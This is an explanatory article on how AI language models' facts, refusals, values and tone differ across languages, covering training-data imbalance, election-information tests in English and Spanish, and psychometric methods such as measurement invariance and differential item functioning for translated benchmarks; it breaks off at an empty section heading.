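# Measuring how AI models behave in different languages, and deciding which differences are acceptable

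## What it means for a model to behave differently across languages

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue and answer text. One model usually handles many languages, but the same request may get different facts, different advice or a refusal depending on the language it is written in. Researchers try to measure the size of these differences and find their causes, partly so that developers can decide which ones to remove.

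Suppose a man asks a model in Hindi for feedback on his plan for a small herbal remedy shop, and someone else sends the same plan to the same model in Russian. The two people may come away with different impressions of how good the plan is. *Claude’s values across models and languages*, Anthropic's July 2026 analysis of conversations with its Claude models, raises this concern using a similar pair of requests.

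### Four things that can differ

A plan for selling herbal products depends on facts, such as which licence the seller needs and what the raw materials cost. A model may give the right licensing rule when asked in Russian but a wrong one, or none, when asked in Hindi. This is a difference in the facts the model has learned, or at least in those it can retrieve in each language. A reviewer can check each reply against the actual rule.

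Now the founder asks for label text claiming that one of his teas cures diabetes. The model might write it in one language and decline in the other. This is a difference in what the model agrees to do, and it can occur even when the model has the same medical facts in both languages.

He also wants to know whether to put the family savings into the shop, and he can't look that up in a reference book. A reply that stresses prudence and duty to one's parents expresses different values and opinions from one that stresses ambition, and both may be sensible advice.

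Finally, a model's manner can differ across languages, including how long and formal its replies are and how much praise it gives before criticism. Some variation in manner is unavoidable. Hindi has three levels of politeness in the word for "you", Russian has two and standard modern English has one, so a model answering in Hindi has to choose between forms of "you", which it doesn't have to do in English.

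The line between manner and values is blurry. If a warm tone convinces the Hindi-speaking founder that his plan is sound, while a dry one prompts the Russian speaker to recheck the numbers, the two have in effect received different advice. Anthropic counts warmth among the values a model expresses. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) instead distinguishes content (what a reply says) from communication (how it says it). Either way, it helps to keep the four apart because they need different tests. For example, checking replies against a licensing database will catch a wrong rule but won't measure tone.

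### How one model comes to serve many languages

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Text in every language usually passes through the same adjustable numbers, called parameters, with no separate parts for Hindi and Russian. What the model learns about profit margins from English text can therefore help it in Hindi, which researchers call transfer. But no step in pretraining compares the model's Hindi answers with its Russian ones. The model learns what tends to follow Hindi text from Hindi text, so if people write about shops or family duty differently in Hindi, its predictions will differ too.

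The supply of text is also uneven. According to W3Techs (2026), a service that surveys web technology, 49.7% of websites whose language it can identify use English, 6.1% use Spanish, and 6.0% use German.

Most developers publish little about their training text. An exception is Apertus, a family of models built by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre to represent more languages than usual. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. By comparison, *ÜberWeb* (2026) puts the multilingual share at 8% for Meta's Llama 3.2 and 12% for SmolLM3, another open model. Yet even in Apertus the languages keep roughly the proportions they have on the web, so a few of them supply most of the non-English text. Quality also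 varies because the developers filtered the multilingual web text for quality and toxicity in only the 20 languages with the most of it. The volume drops off quickly after those, so they left the rest mostly unfiltered.

A pretrained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. To make it do so, developers fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller and more selective set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with good replies. In preference alignment, it learns to favour replies that score well on qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and safety. When training Apertus, developers used a language model to score replies on controversial topics against a written charter of values. These stages strongly influence when a model refuses and which opinions it expresses.

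Fine-tuning examples also cover far fewer languages than the text a model is first trained on. Those for Apertus span 149 languages, which leaves more than 1,600 in which the model was trained on text but not on examples of how to behave as an assistant. The examples are spread unevenly across the 149 languages, with almost 1.3 million of the roughly four million coming from one collection in eight languages. Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers, has some 46,000 examples of its own, while the collection set aside for African languages has 7,339. Romansh has more because Apertus is a Swiss project, not because of how many people speak it. Where examples are few or missing, developers rely on transfer from other languages, and sometimes they try to encourage it. The Apertus mixture includes 1,000 examples in which the question or reply is in a language other than English and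 the reasoning between them is in English.

Apertus is, if anything, a favourable case. Fine-tuning collections are still mostly English, as *Pragyaan* (2025) observes in describing new ones for Indian languages. Developers have usually extended them by translating English examples, filling in templates or writing new examples by hand. Translation takes little effort, but it carries over the situations and assumptions of the English originals, and templates produce repetitive examples. Non-English safety data is especially scarce. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively in English.

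The balance of languages in the training data also changes from one version of a model to the next, so a measurement of how a model behaves in Hindi describes only the version tested. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe how they continued training from the earlier models on a new data mixture. Two large multilingual collections made up 28.6% of the text-only data in the main stages of training but 18% in the final stage, as the share of mathematics and computer code grew.

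Current training does not guarantee that a model will behave the same way in every language. Anthropic suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with abundant data. It also suggests that the kind of text matters, since a model may learn different values from a language whose available text is mostly professional writing. The company does not yet know which properties of its own data produce the differences it sees.

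### High-resource and low-resource languages

Languages are called high-resource or low-resource depending on how much text is available for training and testing models. English is clearly high-resource and Hausa is clearly low-resource, but the labels are used loosely for languages in between. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found "low-resource" or a similar term applied to 1,073 languages, with from a few hundred to more than a billion speakers. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) traces part of the confusion to competing criteria. Lack of data is the most common, but researchers also cite the number of speakers, the lack of software tools or a language's weak standing in schools and government. Quechua, for example, has millions of speakers but still counts as low-resource.

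Whether Swahili counts as a low-resource language depends on the measure. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, note that some researchers call a language low-resource when it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Swahili falls below that line, but Onuoha and colleagues place it between low- and high-resource, based on the number and variety of datasets a developer could find for it.

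Massoud and Ahmadi replace the two labels with a score from 0 to 100 that combines six kinds of resource, including web text, translated sentences, grammars and dictionaries. Most of the 8,168 languages they score have few resources by this measure, with 73.6% scoring below 10 and fewer than 1% above 75.

They also warn that when a developer lists a language as covered, this shows only that the training data included some text in it, not how much text there was or how well the model performs. The reported number of languages can also vary. For the first Apertus models, Hernández-Cano and colleagues give 1,811 languages, Massoud and Ahmadi list 1,849, and Xu and colleagues say "over 1000". If a language has no tests, nobody can check a claim that a model covers it.

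### Variation, consistency and adaptation

Cross-lingual variation is any difference in what a model says or does that correlates with the language of the exchange. The term is deliberately neutral and covers both errors, such as giving the wrong licensing rule in one language, and appropriate differences, such as using a polite pronoun where the language calls for one.

Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer in substance to the same request in different languages. Definitions differ on how similar the answers must be. *Consistency in Language Models* (2025), a survey, requires outputs to be "compatible or equivalent". *MMA-ASIA* (2025), which introduces a test of cultural knowledge, counts a set of languages as consistent on a question only if all the answers are identical. If a Hindi reply says that a shop's rent is too high and a Russian reply says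 that its margins are too thin, the replies are compatible but not identical. The stricter definition suits multiple-choice questions, where the model picks a letter, but under it nearly all free-form advice would count as inconsistent.

A model that answers consistently across languages can still be "simply consistently wrong", as *MultiLoKo* (2025) puts it. For example, it could give both founders the same outdated licensing rule. Raising consistency is therefore not always an improvement, since a developer could in principle do it by making the better answer worse.

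Adaptation is a change in content or manner that fits an answer to the norms or circumstances of the people who use a language. Variation across languages counts as adaptation only if it fits them in this way. Bui and colleagues describe two camps in research on medical questions. Those who take the consistency stance hold that a correct answer does not depend on the language of the question, and they treat any difference as an error. Those who take the adaptation stance hold that correct answers can legitimately differ with the setting. Anthropic says it is not yet sure how much of the variation in its own models is desirable.

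### Why a language is not a culture

The language of a request is a poor guide to how a model should adapt its answer. Bui and colleagues give the example of a medical question in Spanish, which could come from a doctor in Madrid, a patient in Buenos Aires or a community health worker in rural Oaxaca, Mexico. The three largely share a language but differ in their health systems, available resources and local beliefs about illness. An answer adapted to "Spanish speakers" would either fit only one of these places or blur the differences between them.

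Researchers still use language as a stand-in for culture, mostly for convenience, since every request has a language but few mention the country or health system of the person asking. Models seem to make the same association, and *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) describes them as drawing on different cultural information when the language of a question changes.

A prompt's language and the culture it concerns can differ, however. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) separates them deliberately, for instance by asking about American culture in Spanish and about Spanish culture in English. Real users also mix them constantly. The Russian-speaking founder may live in Almaty or Riga, where advice about Russian licences would be useless to him. If his plan names the city, the language gives no further information about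 which rules apply, so the facts in the reply should be the same in Russian as in Hindi. Adapting the content is easier to justify when the plan gives no location, though the model could also ask for one.

### One speaker or many

*Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) describes two simple hypotheses about a multilingual model. Under the polyglot hypothesis, the model resembles one person who speaks many languages and gives the same answer in all of them. If it agrees in English that protecting the environment is important, it also agrees in German. Under the multitude hypothesis, the model resembles many monolingual speakers, each with their own values. It might agree in English that work is a duty towards society but disagree in German.

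The way models learn lends some support to both hypotheses. Shared parameters and transfer between languages favour the polyglot. But models learn each language from a separate body of text, and these differ in amount and kind and are never reconciled in pretraining, which makes the multitude more plausible. Neither hypothesis implies much about manner, since a human polyglot also changes tone between languages without changing her mind. The same hypothesis need not fit a model on every question. For example, its views could be consistent across languages on the environment but vary on work.

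A single pair of replies cannot decide between the hypotheses. Ask a model the same thing twice in Hindi and it may well answer differently, with no change of language to blame. Labat and colleagues therefore put each question from a European values survey to the models many times in every language, changing only trivial features such as the order of the answer options. In general, a measurement of cross-lingual variation involves the following steps:

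1. Settle which kind of difference is in question, and measure it before judging it.
2. Write requests that mean the same thing in every language.
3. Find the noise baseline, which is how much the answers vary within one language when the question is repeated or trivially reworded, and compare the differences between languages with it.
4. Score free-text answers and actions, and check that the scoring works equally well in each language.
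5. Count refusals, keeping harmful and harmless requests apart.
6. Look at real conversations, where people who use different languages also ask for different things.
7. Trace any difference that remains to its source.
8. Decide whether that difference is acceptable.

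## Why differences must be measured before they are judged

Suppose the Hindi-speaking founder gets an encouraging reply about his herbal remedy shop and the Russian-speaking one gets a critical reply. It is tempting to decide straight away whether this is bias or good manners. The argument for measuring first has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To judge whether a difference is acceptable, one has to know what differs, by how much, in which direction and for whom.
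2. Casual comparison cannot establish this, because translation, random variation, the scorer and the mix of users can each create a difference or hide one.
3. Anyone who judges without measuring therefore risks correcting a difference that isn't real, approving a defect or erasing a useful adaptation.

The example of the two founders shows why the first premise is so demanding. The replies might differ only in their opening compliments, or they might give different advice about whether to invest the family savings. If the Hindi reply is warmer, it may be flattering the founder, or the Russian reply may be too harsh. A developer would make the Hindi replies less flattering in the first case and the Russian replies less harsh in the second. It also matters whether everyone who writes in Hindi gets warmer replies or only people with a first business.

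As for the second premise, the translated plan may sound more confident in Hindi than in Russian. The model might have been just as warm in Russian on a second try. A scorer may mistake ordinary Hindi politeness for praise. In real conversations, Hindi speakers may also ask the model about personal projects more often, so Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed.

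Translation and averaging can both hide differences between languages. A translator who clarifies a vague sentence makes the task easier in that language, which may mask a weakness in the model. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) points out that a model could score 60% in two languages while failing on completely different questions in each.

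### Correcting an artefact

In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 250 school maths problems in English and ten other languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of them in English but 80.0% in French. A developer could easily have concluded that the model needed more training on maths in French.

Errors in the test caused most of the gap. In French, two thousand is written as 2.000, and the scoring program read the dot as a decimal point. Fixing this recovered about 10 points, and correcting faulty questions recovered another 8.4. English scores also rose slightly, and the remaining gap was 1.2 points, or three questions.

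But some of the gaps in the study were real. For GPT OSS 20B, a smaller OpenAI model, the corrections cut the French gap from 13.2 points to 2 but the Swahili gap only from 22 to 18.4. Before the corrections, both gaps looked like weaknesses in the model. *XLGoBench* (2026), which tests models on algorithmic tasks, also found gaps that remained after its checks for translation errors.

Random variation in a model's answers can lead a developer to the wrong repair even when users really are getting worse answers. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when an organisation called Kreeda Bharti was established. It answered correctly in Hindi, the language of the source article, but often wrongly in Hebrew. When they asked repeatedly in other languages, the answers scattered around the right year, 1992, which suggests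 that the fact was not missing from the model. After pooling ten answers to each question on two benchmarks, they estimated that answers scattered around the right one in this way for 90–95% of the questions. A user who asks once in Hebrew may still get a wrong date, but adding the fact to the Hebrew training data may not be the right remedy.

### Approving a defect

In 2024 the news outlet Proof News and its partners asked five models 25 questions that an Arizona voter might have, in English and Spanish. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reports that when Meta's Llama 3 was asked in Spanish about being a "federal only voter", it replied with information about voting in Mexico.

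The term refers to Arizona voters who have not provided adequate proof of citizenship and can vote only in federal elections, so an answer about Mexico's procedures is useless to them. Someone who noticed only that the Spanish answers often dealt with Latin America or Spain might miss this and approve of the difference as adaptation to Spanish speakers. Copying the English answer into Spanish would not have helped, because Llama's English answer wrongly linked the term to US territories such as Puerto Rico.

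### Erasing a useful adaptation

The question "What is the emergency number?" has different correct answers in different countries. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, used it to illustrate what a model might lose when developers make it handle all languages more alike. They tested four methods for doing this on Google's Gemma 12B model in six languages. On average, all four improved its answers to academic questions, which have the same answer everywhere, and worsened its answers about local everyday life. One method gained 1.9 points on the academic questions and lost 3.4 on the local ones, so a developer who measured only the academic questions would have counted it as a success.

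Newer evidence suggests that this loss is avoidable. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on three models. The methods that retrained the model did not systematically reduce accuracy on questions about local facts when there was a fixed set of possible answers. When the models answered in their own words, accuracy sometimes fell, by at most 4.3 points.

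Consistency can also improve for a bad reason. After one intervention in the same study, a model called Aya scored 26.5 points higher on consistency between languages but 27.2 points lower on accuracy, because it had started choosing the same option letter for almost every question.

Whether a lost local answer was a useful adaptation also depends on who is asking. Han and colleagues removed country names from the local questions and, for Spanish, counted the answers for Spain as correct, but a Spanish speaker in Texas who asks for the emergency number needs 911 rather than Spain's 112.

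### Why good English results give no assurance

Developers often test most thoroughly in English. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) argue in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* that current safety evaluations rest on the dangerous assumption that a model that handles a moral scenario correctly in English will also handle its translation correctly. In one of their scenarios, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

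How well models understand a text also depends on its language. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) changed only the language of the passage a model had to read, keeping the questions and reference answers the same. Pooled across languages, scores were about 17% lower than in English. Easy tests can miss such gaps. In *XLGoBench*, models got nearly everything right in every language on the simplest tasks, and differences appeared only as the tasks became harder. On one task, GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did better in Chinese than in English.

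The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and online manipulation, tested six chatbots in June 2026, before the US midterm elections, with questions about voting in ten states (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). For each state, the researchers wrote 15 practical questions, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?", and five leading questions based on disputed or false claims, for instance about voting by noncitizens. They asked every chatbot all 200 questions in both English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 responses.

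The researchers first compiled a full answer to each practical question from official sources, including the deadlines and exceptions a voter would need. A language model checked the responses for errors and omissions, and seven analysts then scored them. To check that they had applied the same standard in both languages, the analysts reviewed a sample of 300 responses in which the English and Spanish scores differed most.

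| Result | English | Spanish |
|---|---:|---:|
| Practical questions: accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Practical questions: outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |
| Leading questions: false or misleading claim refuted | 91% | 89% |

Incomplete or ambiguous answers accounted for roughly 64% of the 16-point drop in accurate and complete answers. The Spanish replies were at least as long as the English ones, so a bilingual reader skimming both might not have noticed a missing deadline or exception. Someone who tested only the leading questions would have found almost no gap.

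English scores predicted Spanish scores poorly. In English, 89% of practical answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were accurate and complete, compared with 84% from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In Spanish, GPT-5.5 fell to 82%, while Gemini fell by more than 20 points. Answers for Pennsylvania scored 82% in English, the highest of any state, but only 57% in Spanish.

Part of the cause may be that the chatbots did not always search the web. When a chatbot cited no sources, probably because it had not searched, only a third of its practical answers were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were.

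De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once per chatbot and language, and they describe the differences between models and states as "indicative rather than exact". The overall gap is about 140 answers out of 900 in each language, which is hard to attribute to chance. But some of GPT-5.5's drop of 11 answers out of 150 could be chance. They also chose states with recent rule changes or controversies, so the scores probably don't represent the whole country. And they tested five of the six chatbots through developer interfaces, which may behave differently from the apps that voters use.

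### Measurement contains norms too

One objection is that measurement cannot come before judgement, because someone must first decide what counts as the same answer. For example, *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* bases its measure of consistency on its view that a model should not change its stance on a subjective cultural topic when only the language changes.

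The choice of answer key also affects the measured difference. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) compared two annotators' work in six languages against two answer keys. One key matched the first annotator more often in every language, while the other matched neither annotator consistently more often.

English is often the norm. Da Silva and Eicher define the gap between languages as a drop from the English score. Some training methods in the comparison by Qi and colleagues treat English as correct. When the model's answers in different languages disagree, these methods translate the English answer and train the model to prefer the translation.

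Bui and colleagues find the same habit in medicine, where researchers often translate a test and treat the original answers as correct in every language. They write that consistency is "assumed rather than proven". They describe a study of a health chatbot for women in India, in which the scoring rules penalised dietary advice suited to India because it did not match a list of fish sold in the United States.

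Using English as the reference can also make a model look more consistent than it is. *MuBench* (2025), which covers 61 languages, finds that models' agreement with their English answers is generally higher than their average agreement across all pairs of languages. *MMA-ASIA* adds that strong agreement between pairs does not guarantee agreement across many languages at once. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models may reproduce English norms of discourse in other languages, which a comparison with English could count as a success.

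This is a good reason to distrust a single score, but judging without measuring doesn't avoid the problem. A reviewer who reads two replies and finds the Hindi one too effusive is also applying a standard, perhaps an English or a Russian one, but it is unwritten, so nobody else can check it. Researchers who write their standard down can replace it with another and see whether the result still holds. For instance, they could compare the Hindi reply with advice from Indian business advisers instead of with the English reply.

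A standard can still be wrong when English is not the reference. Qi and colleagues tested one method that selects the answer with the most support across languages, and the selected answers were correct only 39% to 60% of the time, depending on the model and the test. The objection is right, though, that collecting more data with a wrong standard will not reveal the mistake.

### Some verdicts need no data

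Meta's Muse Spark twice gave 4 November 2026 as Election Day, but the correct date was 3 November. Anyone can call this an error, and ask Meta to fix it, without first sampling 2,400 responses.

This is right, but it is a judgment about an answer, not about a difference between languages. To know whether Spanish speakers get such errors more often, someone has to count the errors in both languages. The count also affects how developers fix the errors. When asked about mistakes on Pennsylvania mail ballots, all six chatbots said in at least one language that officials could reject a ballot solely because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong. A court had ruled this out in 2025. A developer who had seen the error only in Spanish might have blamed the model's Spanish, when outdated information was the more likely cause.

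Even judging whether a factual answer is correct can take some research. Arizona voters used to have five business days after an election to resolve a mismatched signature on a mail ballot, but for 2026 the limit is five calendar days. Five of the six chatbots gave the earlier limit. A reviewer who remembered the old rule would have marked their answers correct.

### Measuring as an excuse for delay

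The objection best supported by past events is that companies can keep measuring without fixing anything. In the 2024 test, Proof News and its partners found inaccurate information in 52% of Spanish answers and 43% of English ones. Fortune (2024) reported the results five days before that year's election. Anthropic told Proof News that it had adjusted its systems to better handle Spanish questions about voting, and OpenAI said that it was still refining its own. In June 2026, almost two years later, newer models from both companies still gave Spanish-speaking voters worse answers than English-speaking ones. The two studies used different questions and scoring, so it is unclear from them whether the gap grew or shrank.

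This kind of delay is a real risk, but a measurement only has to be precise enough for the decision at hand. A single run showing an overall gap of 16 points is enough to justify work on Spanish answers, though not to rank ten states reliably. A developer can also correct known errors without waiting for more runs. De la Fuente and colleagues recommend treating the language gap as a priority of its own because they doubt that general improvements in models will close it. Before a test, a developer could announce how large a gap would trigger a fix and when the fix would be due. That would make it harder to respond to an unwelcome result by commissioning another study.

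### What "prerequisite" can mean

Anthropic describes measuring how Claude's values vary by language as "a first step to determining" whether the differences "reflect reasonable variation or should be addressed in training". Judging the differences also requires a standard for how the values should vary across languages, which measurements cannot supply. Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants the model to have, does not specify one. Anthropic says that deciding this would mean weighing the views of the people who speak those languages. Their views may conflict, as they did among the professionals whom Bui and colleagues surveyed about medical answers.

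Measurement is therefore necessary for applying a principle to a case, but not sufficient for choosing the principle. If the principle is that voters should get equally complete information in every language, the ISD figures of 71% and 55% show a breach, which a developer could repair by bringing the Spanish answers up to the English level. If the principle is instead that at least 90% of answers must be accurate and complete in any language, English fails as well, and closing the gap would not be enough.

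## Writing questions that mean the same in every language

A researcher who wants to compare a model's advice in English and Russian might start with this request: "I quit my job last month to open a small herbal remedy shop. What do you think of my plan?" In Russian, the past tense of "quit" has one form for men and another for women, so a direct translation reveals the founder's gender, which the English leaves open. If the model gives men and women different business advice, some of that difference will look like an effect of Russian. Someone has to notice this problem before the researcher can reword the sentence or test both forms.

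The two versions of this request are not equivalent, even though neither contains a mistake. Other pairs differ because the translator made an error, because one version is harder to understand, or because the correct answer depends on where the person lives.

### Where parallel questions come from

Machine translation is cheap enough to put every question into dozens of languages. But translation systems make more mistakes in languages with little text, and models also tend to answer worst in those languages. If nobody reads the Swahili questions, a low Swahili score could come from bad translation or from the tested model's poor Swahili. Using a language model as the translator adds another risk when the same model later takes the test, since questions in its own wording may be unusually easy for it.

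In human translation and review, one person translates and another compares the result with the original. Some teams add a back-translation, in which a third person translates the new version back into English without having seen the source. This exposes lost or reversed meanings, but it is worse at exposing stiff wording, because a word-for-word Hindi sentence that no Hindi speaker would write can come back as good English. Review is slow, which keeps tests small, and it can still miss errors. Peter and colleagues found faulty questions in Multilingual Grade School Math (MGSM), a set of 250 problems, even though professional translators produced it.

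Even in a flawless Hindi translation, a question about whether to form an LLC is still about an American type of company.

Researchers can reuse questions that survey organisations have already had carefully translated, as Labat and colleagues did with a European values survey. Thousands of people have answered these questions, so a model's German and Polish answers can be compared with those of real respondents. But researchers are limited to the survey's topics. No values survey has a question about herbal remedy shops, and an answer on a five-point scale reveals little about the advice a model would give. The questionnaire and articles about its results may also have been in the model's training data.

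The remaining option is to have people write questions from scratch in their own language. A shopkeeper in Jaipur would word the request naturally and would probably ask about something else, such as the licence for an Ayurvedic product. But the questions would no longer be paired across languages. If a model answers 70% of the Hindi questions correctly and 80% of the Russian ones, the Russian questions may have been easier.

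*MultiLoKo*, which tests local knowledge in 31 languages, combines these approaches. It includes questions collected separately for each language, along with translations into and out of English. Scores for a language could differ by more than 20 points between local questions and questions translated from English, and the choice of questions also changed which languages looked hardest. Replacing human translations with machine translations lowered every model's scores.

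Reviewed human translation is usually the best starting point for comparing languages, preferably with some questions originally written in each language so that English isn't always the source. Questions written only in Hindi are better for measuring how well a model serves Hindi speakers, but they don't show whether it would give a Russian speaker the same answer.

### Questions that depend on local facts

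"What is the emergency number?" is easy to translate, but the expected answer may change with the language, as Han and colleagues' experiment showed. A question about the US Constitution has the same answer everywhere, but it is likely to be harder in Telugu if Telugu text seldom discusses it. A question about the boiling point of water probably has neither problem, so an average over all three would be hard to interpret.

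Global MMLU labels such questions. It is a multilingual version of MMLU, a widely used English multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects and draws heavily on American exams. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025), who built Global MMLU, had annotators review a sample of the original questions. Questions that require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect were labeled culturally sensitive, and the rest culturally agnostic. About 28% of the sample was culturally sensitive.

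With the labels, a researcher can measure the gap between languages separately for neutral and sensitive questions. If a model does worse in Swahili on the neutral questions, the likely causes are the translation and the model's command of Swahili. If it does worse only on the sensitive ones, it may just know less about America when asked in Swahili. How much that matters depends on what Swahili speakers want to ask. Without the labels, a test full of American law would make the model look weak in every language except English, and a developer could close much of the gap by teaching the model American law in Swahili.

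Even after a question is labelled sensitive, someone has to write down whether its answer key should stay the same in every language or change with the place. That decision is partly a question of values. It also isn't always clear whether a question is sensitive. A school maths problem about baseball averages has the same answer everywhere, but it is easier for a reader who knows baseball.

### Measurement invariance

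Careful translation and labelling make it more likely that two versions of a test are equivalent, but they don't demonstrate it. Psychologists have been comparing test scores across languages for decades and have a formal criterion for this, measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an argument against evaluating AI with tests designed for humans, state it in the version that the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993. Let X be the score on a test question, or item, let ξ be the trait that the item should measure, and let g be the group a test-taker belongs to. The item is invariant if, for all scores, trait levels y and groups g,

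F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where F is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of scoring at or below any given value. In words, among test-takers with the same level of the trait, the group makes no difference to the scores they are likely to get.

When the groups are languages, this means that a model equally good at arithmetic in Hindi and Russian should have the same chance of solving a given problem in either. Average scores can still differ, since a model may be worse at arithmetic in Hindi, and an invariant test will then show a gap. Checking invariance is meant to ensure that such a gap reflects the model and not the test.

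For questionnaires with graded answers, psychologists often use a simple equation for each item i:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here the loading λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, αᵢ is a constant that raises or lowers all answers to the item, and εᵢ is noise. Suppose the item is "I enjoy taking risks". If the Chinese wording is milder, everyone will agree with it more readily, and α will be higher in Chinese. If the Chinese word for "risks" mainly suggests gambling, the answers will depend less on general boldness, and λ will be lower.

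A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only the loadings to be equal. Researchers can then compare how traits relate to one another in each language, but not average scores, because the constants may differ. When invariance fails, Sühr and colleagues conclude that either the test is flawed or the trait differs between the two groups.

### Finding the questions that shift

Sometimes most of a test works equally well in two languages and a few items cause the trouble. Differential item functioning (DIF) means that a single item is harder or easier in one language than that language's overall difficulty explains. To detect it, a researcher needs an estimate of how difficult each item is. The simplest statistical model for this, the one-parameter or Rasch model, is

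P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The test-taker's ability is θ and the item's difficulty is b, both in units called logits. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. A program looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of right and wrong answers from many language models.

If the researcher does this separately for English and Swahili, she cannot compare the difficulties directly. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged, so each set of estimates has an arbitrary zero point. Swahili may also be harder for the models overall. To correct for both, she uses anchor items, which she has reason to think are stable across languages. She calculates the average change in their difficulty between the two sets of estimates and subtracts it from the change in every other item's difficulty.

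For example, suppose the anchors come out 0.8 logits harder in Swahili than in English. Another item has a difficulty of 0.5 in English and 2.44 in Swahili, a raw difference of 1.94. Its own shift is

Δb = (2.44 − 0.5) − 0.8 = 1.14 logits.

A model with an ability of 0.5 has a 50% chance of answering this item correctly in English. Its chance in Swahili is σ(−1.14), or about 24%, after the overall effect of the language is removed. If the researcher had skipped the anchors, she would have concluded that the item lowered the chance to 13%. The same shift lowers a stronger model's chance by less, for example from 90% in English to 74%.

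This method relies on the anchors being translated well. If a translator made the same mistake in all of them, such as using an unfamiliar word for "how many", its effect would be counted as part of the general difficulty of Swahili and subtracted. DIF analysis finds items that behave differently from the others, so it will miss a fault that all the items share.

### How often translated questions shift

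In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied this method to two translated tests. They gave the 250 MGSM problems to 102 language models in 11 languages, and 400 Global MMLU questions to 103 models in seven. This produced 568,900 answers, each marked right or wrong.

To choose the anchors, they ranked the items by difficulty in each language and took the quarter whose ranks changed least across languages. On MGSM this gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test. They then compared each remaining item with its English version and set the threshold for flagging so that only about 5% of flagged items should be false alarms.

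On MGSM, an average of 48% of the tested items had shifted significantly relative to English. The share ranged from 34% to 63% across languages, with Swahili and Telugu tied for the highest. On Global MMLU, the average was 32%.

| Global MMLU, compared with English | Tested items that shifted | Average size of shift (logits) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spanish | 21% | 1.05 |
| French | 22% | 1.12 |
| German | 25% | 1.33 |
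| Chinese | 26% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 27% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69% | 2.67 |

Swahili strongly affects the average, which would be 24% without it. The percentages also exclude the anchors, which were the most stable items. On MGSM, 48% of the 187 non-anchor problems is about 90 problems, or 36% of the whole test.

The average shift was 1.14 logits on MGSM, the size used in the example above, and 1.50 on Global MMLU. These averages ignore whether items became easier or harder, and they include shifts too small to be significant. For a model that would have had an even chance of answering correctly, Dhar and colleagues convert them into a change of roughly 22 percentage points in that chance, and 38 points among the flagged items.

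The items still kept much of their order of difficulty after translation. On a scale where 0 means the rankings in different languages are no more alike than chance and 1 means they are identical, agreement was 0.54 on MGSM and between 0.51 and 0.66 in the six subject areas of Global MMLU. The order was most similar in German and Russian and least similar in French and Telugu.

Agreement was higher in science and medicine than in the other subjects, which fits the idea that scientific questions translate well. But science, technology and mathematics also had the largest share of shifted items, 45%, compared with 24% in the humanities. Both can be true because items can keep roughly the same order while the distances between them change. Researchers therefore still need to run the check on scientific questions.

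Dhar and colleagues also fitted two statistical models with more parameters. One adds a parameter for discrimination, or how sharply an item separates stronger language models from weaker ones, and the other adds both discrimination and the chance of guessing correctly. Discrimination estimates agreed poorly between languages, at only 0.13 to 0.32. This matters to developers who want to save money by running only the most informative half of a test. When the researchers selected that half using difficulty in one language, it ranked new language models in another language much as the full test did, with a correlation of 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global MMLU. Selecting items with all three parameters lowered the Global MMLU correlation to 0.73.

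A translated test can be good enough for deciding which of two models is better in Swahili, even if translation has changed many of its questions, because both models answer the same questions. It is less reliable for measuring how much worse one model is in Swahili than in English.

All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and the pattern may differ in the much larger models that most people use. Both tests started in English, and four of the seven Global MMLU languages are European. The significance tests also treat the models as independent, but many openly available models are variants of the same few originals and probably make the same mistakes, which would make some shifts look more certain than they are.

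### What a shifted question can mean

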